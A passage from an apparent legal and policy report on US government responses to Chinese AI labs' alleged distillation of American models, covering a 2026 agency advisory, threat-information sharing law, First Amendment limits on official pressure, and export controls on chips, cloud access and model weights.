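The agencies gave more detail than such documents usually contain. For each company, they listed the American models it had allegedly distilled, usually with dates and the abilities it sought. But they attributed the campaigns without reproducing the account records or intercepted messages behind their conclusions. They did cite DeepSeek's own technical report to argue that its advertised training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of acquiring data by distillation. There are good reasons to withhold the rest, since publishing it could reveal how the NSA gathers intelligence or expose the providers' customer data, but readers have to take most of the attribution on trust.

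Some of the checkable details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. R1 came out in January 2025, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, so neither model could have been used to train the original version of R1. The agencies may have meant the updates to V3 that DeepSeek published late in 2025, but in that case their end date of mid-2025 is wrong.

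The list for Moonshot also has oddities. It includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI releases for free under a licence that lets anyone download and use it. It also lists both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, two names for the same Google model. These errors don't make the central accusation false, but they suggest that nobody checked the lists carefully against release dates and licences. A provider should be wary of treating every line as established.

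Some of the advisory's evidence is also not fully independent of the companies, even though three agencies issued it. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the agencies' claim that MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours, a claim Anthropic had already published in February. It also notes that the agencies cited industry disclosures about large proxy networks. The NSA may well have confirmed these accounts from its own sources, but if it didn't, the advisory adds no independent evidence on those points.

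China rejected the accusations. An embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called them a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry" (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). The six companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment. A year earlier, DeepSeek had told the referees of its paper in *Nature* that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages in its training data contained text written by AI.

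No independent study appears to have tested the agencies' attribution against account records, and doing so would probably require the providers' cooperation. The available assessments are narrower. A Just Security article that favours sanctions on the laboratories said in the spring that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any one of them. SecureWorld concluded that the agencies had presented government awareness as an inference, without documenting it. In July, American and British government testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 did much worse than other leading models on cyber tasks. That is consistent with Kratsios's remark about imperfect copies, but a model developed without distillation could have scored the same.

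The number of exchanges alone doesn't show how much the copying helped. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude are a tiny amount of data compared with the trillions of tokens in a large model's basic training. But DeepSeek reported using only about 800,000 examples in one of the later stages of training R1, and at that stage a much smaller number of well-chosen answers could make a difference.

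The public evidence is fairly good that people connected with several Chinese laboratories used American models on a large scale through disguised accounts. The evidence that this was the core of their development work is weaker, and the evidence about what Beijing knew is weakest. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI, an American company, also used OpenAI's output to train its models. xAI's Grok is among the models the agencies want to protect.

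### Sharing between companies under the 2015 Act

The third recommendation is the hardest to carry out, because competitors who exchange information about customers may face antitrust and privacy claims. SecureWorld said the agencies did not specify who would organise the sharing or what would protect the participants. Some sharing already happens through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But it remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust law allowed, according to an April Bloomberg report cited by Just Security.

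The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 comes closest to answering this question. It lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with each other and with the government for a cybersecurity purpose. An indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as the network address an attacker uses, a method of defeating a security control, or a description of stolen data. A defensive measure is a technique for detecting or stopping the threat. Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

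In return, the Act protects the company from lawsuits over sharing that follows the Act's rules. To keep this protection when sharing with the government, a company generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's channel. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists other benefits, including an antitrust exemption and confidential treatment for commercial information given to the government. The Act does not require companies to share information or to act on warnings they receive. It also does not shield a provider that closes a customer's account because of what it learned.

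It is uncertain whether distillation counts as a cybersecurity threat under the Act. The Act defines such a threat as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of the system or the information in it. The definition excludes any action that "solely" breaks consumer terms of service or a consumer licence.

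A company seeking protection would argue that distillers defeat security controls when they get around regional blocks, and attack confidentiality when they trick a model into revealing reasoning the provider hides. A customer suing the company would reply that the model answered questions as designed and that the distillers broke only a contract. The agencies themselves described the access as a violation of terms of use. The exclusion covers only consumer terms, so the customer's argument is stronger where distillers used personal subscriptions than where they held business accounts.

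No court seems to have decided this. The large campaigns probably fall outside the exclusion because they involve fraudulent registration and disguised locations. A single customer who pays under their real name and trains a small model on the answers would be much harder to call a threat. The other suspicions are easier to classify. Stealing model weights from a protected system is clearly covered, and so is using a model to break into networks. Asking a model for help with a biological weapon is probably not covered, because the harm is not to an information system.

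A cautious provider would share network addresses and timing patterns tied to fraudulent accounts but withhold customers' names and prompts. A Just Security article calls for firmer legal protection through antitrust guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, followed by a statutory safe harbour for sharing information about listed AI risks. The two agencies issued similar guidance on cybersecurity in 2014, and Congress turned it into the exemption in the 2015 Act.

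The Act has also lapsed twice. It expired on 30 September 2025, was revived by a temporary extension, and expired again at the end of January 2026. Congress renewed it in February, with retroactive effect, until 30 September, and a further stopgap extended it into December, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). As of 23 November, it was due to expire on 11 December, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The Act is therefore in force at the start of December 2026, but will lapse after the 11th unless Congress renews it again. If it lapses, it will continue to protect sharing that took place before the expiry. New sharing would still be lawful in many cases, but a company's lawyers would have to assess each exchange under ordinary antitrust and privacy law.

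DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that industry groups want to use the annual defence bill to extend the law to 2035. Federal News Network identifies Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, as the main obstacle because he wants the renewal to address free speech.

### Confidential warnings to likely victims

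CISA already sends many confidential warnings, but to organisations that ransomware gangs have broken into rather than to providers about their customers. These gangs often wait hours or days after breaking into a network before locking its files. Under a programme that CISA announced in 2023, security researchers and companies report signs of such break-ins, and CISA's staff contact the organisation before the gang locks the files. CISA counted more than 1,200 of these pre-ransomware notifications in 2023 and more than 2,100 in 2024. These figures are for warnings, not attacks prevented, because nobody can know how many of the intruders would have locked the files.

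CISA sends these warnings to the likely victim, who has every reason to act and loses only some staff time if the warning is mistaken. If a notice to a suspect's cloud provider is mistaken, the customer may lose its service and never learn why. The warnings show that CISA can alert organizations privately, quickly and in large numbers, but they are a poor guide to how accurate a warning about a customer needs to be.

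Distillation falls between the two cases, because the model provider is both the suspect's supplier and the victim. CISA could privately warn Anthropic about a set of accounts, much as it warns a hospital about an intruder.

### When a recommendation becomes coercion

The First Amendment limits what officials can achieve by pressuring an intermediary. The leading case began with a commission that Rhode Island set up in 1956 to protect young people from indecent books. The commission could not ban a book or punish a seller, but it sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what they had done. One wholesaler, which received at least 35 notices, stopped ordering the listed books and returned its unsold copies.

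Four publishers sued, although the commission had written to the distributor, not to them. The Supreme Court ruled for them in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), holding that the notices amounted to informal censorship. So an agency cannot defend a notice merely by saying it has no power to punish those who ignore the notice. A party that never received the notice can also sue if the pressure was aimed at its speech. The Court did not forbid officials to consult distributors about how to comply with the law.

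*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, the regulator who supervised banks and insurers in New York. According to the NRA, after a school shooting in 2018 she told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. She also sent banks and insurers letters encouraging them to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA. The Supreme Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to stop doing business with it, but they may not threaten official action to punish or suppress its speech. The NRA still lost its claim for damages in 2025, when an appeals court granted Vullo immunity because the law had not been clear enough at the time.

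Courts commonly consider four factors: the wording and tone of the message, whether the official has regulatory authority over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned bad consequences. On these factors, the September advisory looks like persuasion. The agencies recommended and urged checks, and neither the NSA nor CISA regulates model providers. The FBI can investigate providers, which weighs somewhat toward coercion under *Bantam Books*, but the advisory didn't threaten those that declined to follow its recommendations. The sanctions that officials had mentioned in July were for the Chinese companies, not the providers.

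Some hypothetical messages to a cloud provider show where the line might fall:

| Message | Probable view of a court |
|---|---|
| A public advisory recommends closer checks on accounts with certain signs | Persuasion |
| CISA writes privately that a customer may be a front, and leaves the decision to the provider | Persuasion, although the customer cannot answer the accusation |
| An agency that is deciding on the provider's export licence sends the same letter, then telephones each week to ask whether the account is closed | Doubtful, and close to *Bantam Books* |
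| An official offers to drop an unrelated investigation if the provider drops the customer | A threat of the kind alleged in *Vullo* |

Even the last message breaks this particular rule only if the official is trying to punish or suppress speech. Renting chips is not obviously speech, and the government objects to distillers because they copy models, regardless of their opinions. A research institute that lost access to a model after using it to write criticism of the government would have a much better case. Courts have not settled how far training or querying a model counts as expression. An official may also truthfully tell a provider that serving a certain customer would break the law.

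The customer would still have to prove that the government caused the loss. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued federal officials, including some at the FBI and CISA, over pressure on platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether the pressure was unconstitutional. The platforms had their own reasons to remove posts and had begun doing so before much of the contact. The plaintiffs also could not link their losses to particular officials or show that they were likely to be harmed again.

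A distiller would face the same difficulty. Anthropic was closing such accounts months before the September advisory, so a customer it dropped in October could hardly show that the agencies were responsible. Causation would be easier to prove if a cloud provider had no complaint about a customer until an agency wrote to it. The agency's information also matters most in such cases, so an agency that writes to cloud providers about named customers has more reason to choose its words carefully than one that writes to the victims of copying.

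### Whether a customer abroad could invoke the limit

A company in Hangzhou or Beijing probably could not bring a First Amendment claim. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), the Supreme Court held 5–3 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. The case concerned foreign affiliates of American charities, and the Court found that they did not gain those rights through their American partners. On that reasoning, renting a server in Virginia would probably not give a Chinese laboratory constitutional protection.

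An American subsidiary is in a different position, because a company incorporated and operating in the United States has rights of its own even if its owner is foreign. So does an American start-up that a provider mistakes for a front. A provider could also object to pressure on its own speech, though it has little reason to fight a government agency over one account. American users may have a further claim, since the Supreme Court held in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) that the government could not require people to request delivery of foreign political mail. That ruling falls well short of establishing a right to have a foreign company keep its cloud account.

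Most American customers would face an earlier, practical obstacle, because they may not know that there is an official to sue. A customer whose provider closes an account after a confidential letter may see only a standard message about the terms of service, whereas the publishers in *Bantam Books* could find out about the notices from their distributor.

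## Using export controls to make a notice binding

The Commerce Department can turn a warning into a legal duty because export control law depends partly on what a supplier knows. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which require a licence to send certain goods, software and technology to certain countries. The regulations also contain "catch-all" controls, under which a supplier needs a licence even for an ordinary item if it knows that the recipient will use it for a prohibited purpose, such as building a nuclear weapon. A supplier with no reason to suspect such a purpose does not need this licence, but once BIS tells it of the purpose, it needs one to send the same goods to the same customer.

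### Knowledge and red flags

"Knowledge" in the regulations includes not only certainty but also awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). BIS can infer this awareness from evidence that a company consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. If a sales manager hears that a customer in Kuala Lumpur is buying servers for a Chinese military laboratory and asks his staff not to mention it again, the company probably has knowledge in the legal sense.

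The manager's request is an example of self-blinding, or shutting out information that would normally reach the company. The regulations' guidance on customers warns against this, but doesn't require a company to investigate every customer. Without a red flag, a company can generally rely on what a customer says about how it will use the goods. When a red flag appears, the company must inquire. If it finds no satisfactory explanation, it must either hold off on the transaction or submit the facts to BIS, usually in a licence application.

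A letter from BIS can supply the red flag. For example, BIS might write that a customer shares an address with a Chinese missile laboratory. The customer may be an unrelated tenant on another floor, but the supplier has to find out before it ships the goods.

Another rule, General Prohibition Ten, forbids companies to sell, store, use or service an item if they know that someone has violated the regulations in connection with it, or is about to. The rule applies even if someone else exported the item. A cloud provider that buys a data centre abroad and then learns that a smuggler supplied the chips could break the law by continuing to run them.

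Some violations do not require knowledge. BIS can fine a company that sent a controlled chip to China without a licence even if the company made an honest mistake. In such cases, a warning matters only as an aggravating factor.

### The guidance of May 2025

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, published on 13 May 2025, is the closest thing in export control to a FinCEN advisory. It is mainly for companies that sell AI chips and servers, and it lists eleven red flags in five groups.

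| Subject | Red flags |
|---|---|
| Purchase history | The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022; or it did, but received many more afterwards |
| Address and public presence | A home address, with more chips than one person could use; little or no presence online, or suspicious differences between the English and other versions of the website; an address the same as or close to that of a party on a US restricted list; an end user whose address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company |
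| Destination and ownership | An unknown installation address, or a customer that won't say where its ultimate parent is; a purchaser in a country that needs a licence |
| Fit with the order | A recipient with no obvious use for the chips, such as a mail centre or freight forwarder; a data centre that can't confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run them |
| Cloud services | A cloud provider that can't confirm that its users are not headquartered in China |

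A buyer that appeared after October 2022, when the United States first restricted these chips, could be a front for an older buyer in China. But this red flag also applies to almost every AI start-up founded since OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month. A data centre with no power supply for its servers is a much better sign of diversion. BIS gave no figures on how often each red flag had turned up in real diversions or in ordinary sales.

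BIS also recommended seven due diligence actions. A supplier should check a new customer's date of incorporation, its ownership, and whether its line of business matches the order. Before doing business, the supplier should tell the customer which destinations need a licence, and get a certificate that names the end user and the intended use. It should ask the data centre to confirm in writing that the end user may operate there and that the building can run the servers, preferably with a site visit or an outside audit. It should also find out whether the data centre can run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips.

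A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts would run roughly 8,000 chips, before allowing for cooling. BIS reasoned that a site of that size could train AI models for parties in "countries of concern" and called for additional scrutiny. Crossing the 10-megawatt threshold does not in itself trigger a licence requirement.

The guidance also covers training a model for a party headquartered in China, in Macau, or in another country in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo. Training for such a party may require a licence if the supplier knows that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS named three ways to fall under this control:

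- sending chips to a cloud provider that will use them for the training
- turning over chips that are already abroad to this use
- as a US person, providing any support or service that may assist the training

A cloud provider therefore doesn't need a licence under these controls just because it knows that its customer is Chinese. It can train a shopping assistant for a retailer in Hangzhou without one, but it needs a licence to train a model that it knows will sort intercepted messages for the Chinese army.

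The catch-all controls, the definition of knowledge and the ban on proceeding with knowledge of a violation are binding law, but the red flags and the due diligence actions are advice. A supplier can ignore all eighteen items without breaking the law, as long as it doesn't make an unlawful sale. If it follows the advice and a customer refuses to answer, the refusal may give it a red flag it would not otherwise have had. This gives a careless company a reason not to ask. The warning against self-blinding only partly removes that reason, because a company can have no routine for asking.

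### "Is informed" letters

Several sections of the regulations let BIS impose a licence requirement by "is informed" letter when particular items, customers or destinations carry an unacceptable risk of a prohibited use. A senior official must give the notice or direct that it be given. A notice from CISA or the FBI could not create the requirement, even if it described the same customer in the same words.

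The requirement can take effect as soon as the company receives the letter, without a published finding or comment period. In urgent cases, the official can give the notice orally and confirm it in writing within two working days. By contrast, FinCEN's ban on Huione took more than six months.

BIS told American suppliers by letter in September 2020 that exports to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, carried an unacceptable risk of military use. The suppliers needed licences even though SMIC denied any military ties and said it had received no official notice.

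More recent letters have mostly covered products. Nvidia told investors that a letter of 26 August 2022 required a licence, effective immediately, to export its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia, and that about $400 million of sales in the next quarter were at risk. In April 2025, BIS imposed a similar requirement on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the existing limits. Nvidia expected the change to cost it up to $5.5 billion, largely for stock and purchase commitments. The next month, BIS sent letters imposing licence requirements on Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, which make chip-design software. BIS withdrew those requirements about five weeks later, after a trade agreement with China, so it can evidently lift a letter quickly and for reasons unrelated to the recipient's conduct.

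According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter on 12 June 2026 requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The government was reportedly worried about a method of bypassing the models' safeguards that would let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Two weeks later, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos, but not for Fable.

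According to Mondaq, treating a model as a controlled item is novel, and so is treating access to one as an export. One of the letter's two legal grounds was a provision on diversion to foreign military intelligence, which is a narrow basis for cutting off every foreigner. If the interpretation survives, BIS could use the same kind of letter to bar a model provider from serving one suspected distiller. The episode also suggests that a letter's effect depends on how well the provider knows its customers. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so a restriction on foreigners led to a worldwide shutdown.

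### The Entity List

BIS added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020, three months after it sent the letters to SMIC's suppliers. The list is public and applies to anyone who handles items subject to the regulations, including foreign companies.

| | "Is informed" letter | Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | BIS | A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and in some cases the Treasury |
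| Who must comply | The company that receives it | Anyone supplying the listed party with items the entry covers |
| What the customer learns | Possibly nothing | Its name is in the Federal Register, and it can ask for removal |
| How a supplier loses out | A competitor without a letter may take the business | All suppliers face the same requirement |
| How a customer evades it | It buys from another supplier | It buys through a company that is not on the list |

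The committee needs reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that a party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. It does not have to find a violation. In the May 2025 guidance, BIS warned that it might list foreign companies for training models that could support military intelligence even if they had broken no rule. (Bills in Congress would use the list against distillers, and a later section discusses them.)

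A listing creates a licence requirement that in practice comes close to a ban. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports that BIS added 142 parties in the 2025 fiscal year and granted only 16 new licences for listed companies in the last three quarters of 2025. In July 2025, BIS fined Cadence $95 million for supplying chip-design software and hardware to listed parties in China.

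Suppliers also have to keep checking their customers after a sale. Lambda Research, an American company that makes optical design software, paid $2 million in October 2026 to settle 66 alleged violations. Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026) explains that some of them arose because Lambda kept making software updates available to an existing customer after BIS had listed that customer. Lambda could have sent this kind of software to most buyers without a licence. BIS treated Lambda's lack of written procedures and trained staff as aggravating factors.

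BIS lists companies individually, so a subsidiary of a listed company is not automatically on the list. In September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties, but it suspended the rule that November. PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026) lists a notice extending the suspension. During the suspension, a listed parent is still a red flag, and a supplier still has to ask whether the goods are really for the parent.

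### Renting chips instead of buying them

Egan and Heim pointed out the rental gap in 2023. It arose from BIS's advice that a provider of computing power does not ship or transmit anything to the user. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips. Many of the chips went to data centres that served Chinese customers, although smugglers probably took some of the rest into China.

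BIS closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to have a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The data centre's operator also needs a licence if it later puts existing chips to this use. The only exemption is for systems that do nothing but recommend products or content, such as those of online shops. A supplier relying on this exemption must report the arrangement to BIS.

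BIS measures computing power in total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. The limit is 12 million TPP in one data centre or across several linked ones. According to National Law Review, 758 H100 chips or 334 of the newer B200s would exceed it. The H100s would draw about one megawatt, a tenth of the figure in the 2025 guidance. Like the threshold Egan and Heim proposed, the limit would still miss someone who copies a model through ordinary subscriptions.

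The rule also makes customer checks close to compulsory. A chip seller must obtain information on how the data centre screens its own customers, including whether anyone in China, Macau or another D:5 country owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller has knowledge of the prohibited use until the seller resolves the red flag. A data centre that doesn't check its customers may therefore be unable to buy chips. This is much stronger than the 2025 guidance, under which a refusal to answer only "may be" a red flag.

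Under the new rule, BIS can also send "is informed" letters telling a company that specified items carry an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to, the restricted kind of data centre, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The company then needs a licence even if it had no independent knowledge of the risk, according to Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026). This is probably the most useful export power for a notice about a suspicious cloud customer.

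BIS can also attach checks to individual licences. A January 2026 policy on chip exports to China (Federal Register, 2026) requires the recipient to run "rigorous" KYC procedures to stop prohibited parties from using the chips remotely.

The new rule covers exports and transfers within foreign countries. National Law Review concludes that it does not cover computing power rented from a data centre in the United States, because the chips have not left the country. A Chinese company can still rent that computing power unless another law prohibits it.

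One such law is the control on support by US persons. US persons include American citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, companies organised under American law and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. They need a licence to provide services that they know will assist certain weapons programmes or foreign military intelligence. The control doesn't depend on anything crossing a border, so it can apply to an American provider's servers in Virginia or to an American engineer working for a data centre in Johor. But it covers only those uses, so it doesn't restrict training a commercial chatbot or copying a rival's model unless the supplier knows that the result will go to a prohibited user.

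**Legal authority.** BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the export control statute to remote use through the cloud. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bill has not become law, and argues that it is unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. The best argument for BIS is that it is controlling the use of a physical chip, and that it has long treated a change of use abroad as a "transfer". But the chip stays in the same rack under the same operator, and the customer receives only a service. I think BIS has a stronger legal case for restricting sales of chips to a data centre than for requiring a foreign operator to get a licence for its existing customers.

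BIS's claims about past conduct are weaker. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a third country "for" a company headquartered in China. BIS now says that this requirement always covered data centres where a Chinese company bought the chips or used more than half of the computing power, and that violators should report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the assertions about earlier projects "contestable". A company that relied on the older advice about cloud services could reasonably complain. The rule's origin was also unusual, since BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

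Congress may yet supply the missing authority. Eastland reported for Bloomberg in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence authorisation bill. The act includes provisions to prevent Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text, so it was unclear whether these provisions match the Remote Access Security Act or confirm the powers that BIS has claimed. The emphasis on overseas sites suggests that they would not cover data centres in the United States. The bill still had to pass, but Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year for half a century.

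### Export control of model weights

A thief can take a model out of the country by copying the files that contain its weights. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration introduced the first export control on model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, with exceptions for certain companies in the United States and allied countries. It did not cover models whose weights anyone could download.

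According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), companies generally had to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. It did not rescind it for 18 months, and the control stayed in the regulations during that time.

In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office decided that BIS's announcement was itself a rule. Federal agencies must send rules to Congress before they can take effect, and BIS had not done so. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and advised companies to keep assessing their exports against it. So a developer that sent its weights to a foreign data centre had BIS's assurance that it would not enforce the rule, but was not legally exempt from it.

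The November rule settled the question for future exports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the rule deleted the control on weights and a companion provision on certain weights produced abroad. The government has five years to act on earlier violations, but it would find it hard to justify punishing companies that relied on its own announcement.

The repeal probably makes little difference to the thief, who would not have applied for a licence and is already breaking laws against hacking and stealing trade secrets. The control would have been more useful against a third party. If BIS had told a foreign cloud provider that a customer was running illegally exported weights, General Prohibition Ten could have made it unlawful to keep hosting the weights. This is now harder to argue. Unpublished weights probably still fall under the regulations as ordinary software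 or technology, but exporting them would usually require a licence only for an embargoed country, a listed party or a prohibited use. BIS could impose a new requirement on a single developer by letter, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic, but only after identifying the model at risk.

### A letter about a Singapore subsidiary

Suppose BIS notifies an American cloud provider in writing that one of its customers, a software company in Singapore, has an ultimate parent in Shenzhen. The customer rents 500 H100 chips in the provider's Singapore data centre and another 300 in Virginia. It has also ordered servers with advanced chips for its own office.

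**Hardware.** The provider needs a licence before it delivers the servers. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that this has been the law since November 2023 for any company with a Chinese ultimate parent, wherever the company itself is. The letter notifies the provider that this existing requirement applies. Since 19 November, advanced chips bound for Singapore have also needed a licence because of the destination. American-headquartered recipients are exempt from the destination rule if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports, so the provider can still stock its own Singapore data centre without a destination-based licence.

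**Rented access in Singapore.** An H100 counts for 15,832 TPP, so the customer's 500 chips come to about 7.9 million, which is below the limit. If the customer asks for 300 more there, the total rises to about 12.7 million, and the provider needs a licence before agreeing. The provider should also look at its other Chinese customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds that the rule does not make clear whether operators must add separate customers together, and a cautious provider would assume that they must. If the 500 chips are more than half of the data centre's computing power, the older rule on chips "for" a Chinese company may also apply.

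These calculations apply if the letter is only a warning. If it is an "is informed" letter under the new rule, the provider needs a licence for the exports or transfers BIS has specified, even if it believes the customer is below the limit.

The letter changes very little if the customer is renting access to the 300 chips in Virginia. The provider can keep renting them out unless it knows that the work supports a prohibited weapons programme or military intelligence, and having a Chinese parent company does not establish that. If BIS also wrote that the parent builds surveillance systems for the Chinese army, the provider would have to find out what the customer was training before continuing.

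The provider does not have to close the customer's existing account just because BIS has named the customer's parent. If the customer had been above the limit in Singapore before 19 November, the provider would need a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that applying by that date is not enough. An operator without a licence would "face future export restrictions", which BIS did not specify.

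The customer may also have its own servers in the provider's building, perhaps bought from someone else without a licence. BIS said in May that, "until further notice", its guidance did not require genuine data centre operators who otherwise comply with the regulations to stop using or servicing such equipment. The provider would be unwise to treat that as permanent permission, particularly now that it knows who the parent is. It should also check whether the customer itself is on the Entity List. If so, the provider may need a licence to send even a routine software update to Singapore.

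## Special measures for cloud accounts, and the bills in Congress

Export controls miss most of the computing power that foreigners rent from data centres inside the United States. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, could reach much of it. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make American cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities and let the Secretary of Commerce ban or restrict particular foreign customers. It was aimed at hackers who rent American servers to attack American targets.

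The Department of Commerce asked for ideas in September 2021 and received 21 comments. It published its draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), more than two years later. By then President Biden had issued Executive Order 14110 on AI, so the draft also called for reports on foreigners who train large models.

No provider has to follow the draft. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a Georgetown University database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in March 2025, and no final rule or formal withdrawal appears to have followed. It remains the most detailed American plan for issuing binding notices about suspected cloud customers.

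### How the Secretary would restrict a customer

If a foreign hosting company rented servers from an American provider and sublet them to hackers, the Secretary could open a case with or without a referral from another agency or a cloud provider. A provider that had already closed the company's account could therefore ask the government to keep the company off competing platforms too.

The department would then review its own information and public sources. The Secretary would consult the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence, and the Secretaries of State, the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security. To impose special measures, the Secretary would need "reasonable grounds" for one of two conclusions.

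| | Measure against a jurisdiction | Measure against a named person or company |
|---|---|---|
| Required finding | A significant number of foreigners there obtain American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or offer services that others use for it | The target has an established pattern of doing either |
| Factors | How much malicious activity comes from there; whether hackers obtained services there, including through resellers; how well the authorities cooperate with American investigators | How far the target uses or supports malicious activity; how much legitimate business it does; whether a milder step would be enough |
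| Effect | A ban or conditions on accounts held by foreigners located there | A ban or conditions on accounts held by the target or on its behalf |

Before choosing a measure, the Secretary would also have to consider the cost to American providers, the harm to legitimate business, and the effects on matters such as foreign policy and criminal investigations. These factors would matter most for a jurisdiction-wide ban, which would stop a hospital from renting servers because of what hackers in the same country had done.

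The draft does not list the conditions the Secretary could impose, but they could presumably include enhanced checks. For example, the hosting company might keep its account if it identified everyone it sublet servers to.

The Secretary would publish an unclassified explanation in the Federal Register and notify two congressional committees within ten days. The draft is inconsistent about when the measure would take effect. According to the preamble, the decision would take effect 30 days after publication. The text of the rule would impose the measure immediately but would not require providers to act for 180 days, which would give the hosting company plenty of time to open accounts under another name. The measure would also expire after 365 days unless the Secretary published an extension, so under that text providers might have to enforce it for only 185 days.

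The draft has no procedure for a customer to seek reconsideration. The Secretary would not have to notify the customer in advance, invite comments or answer a request for removal. By contrast, a provider that the department proposed to fine would get a written explanation and 30 days to object. A wrongly named customer would have to persuade the department informally, go to court or wait for the measure to expire.

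The threshold closely follows that of section 311, which FinCEN used against Huione and which also requires "reasonable grounds". The cloud version is stricter in one respect, because a named customer must have shown a pattern of conduct, whereas FinCEN has to find only that its target is a "primary money laundering concern". But FinCEN can begin by ordering banks to collect information, while the Secretary of Commerce could only ban accounts or attach conditions to them, and would need to gather the evidence some other way.

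### Which AI customers the measures would cover

The draft defines malicious activity as an attempt to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems or the information on them. That would clearly cover renting servers to break into a power company, with or without an AI model's help, or to steal model weights.

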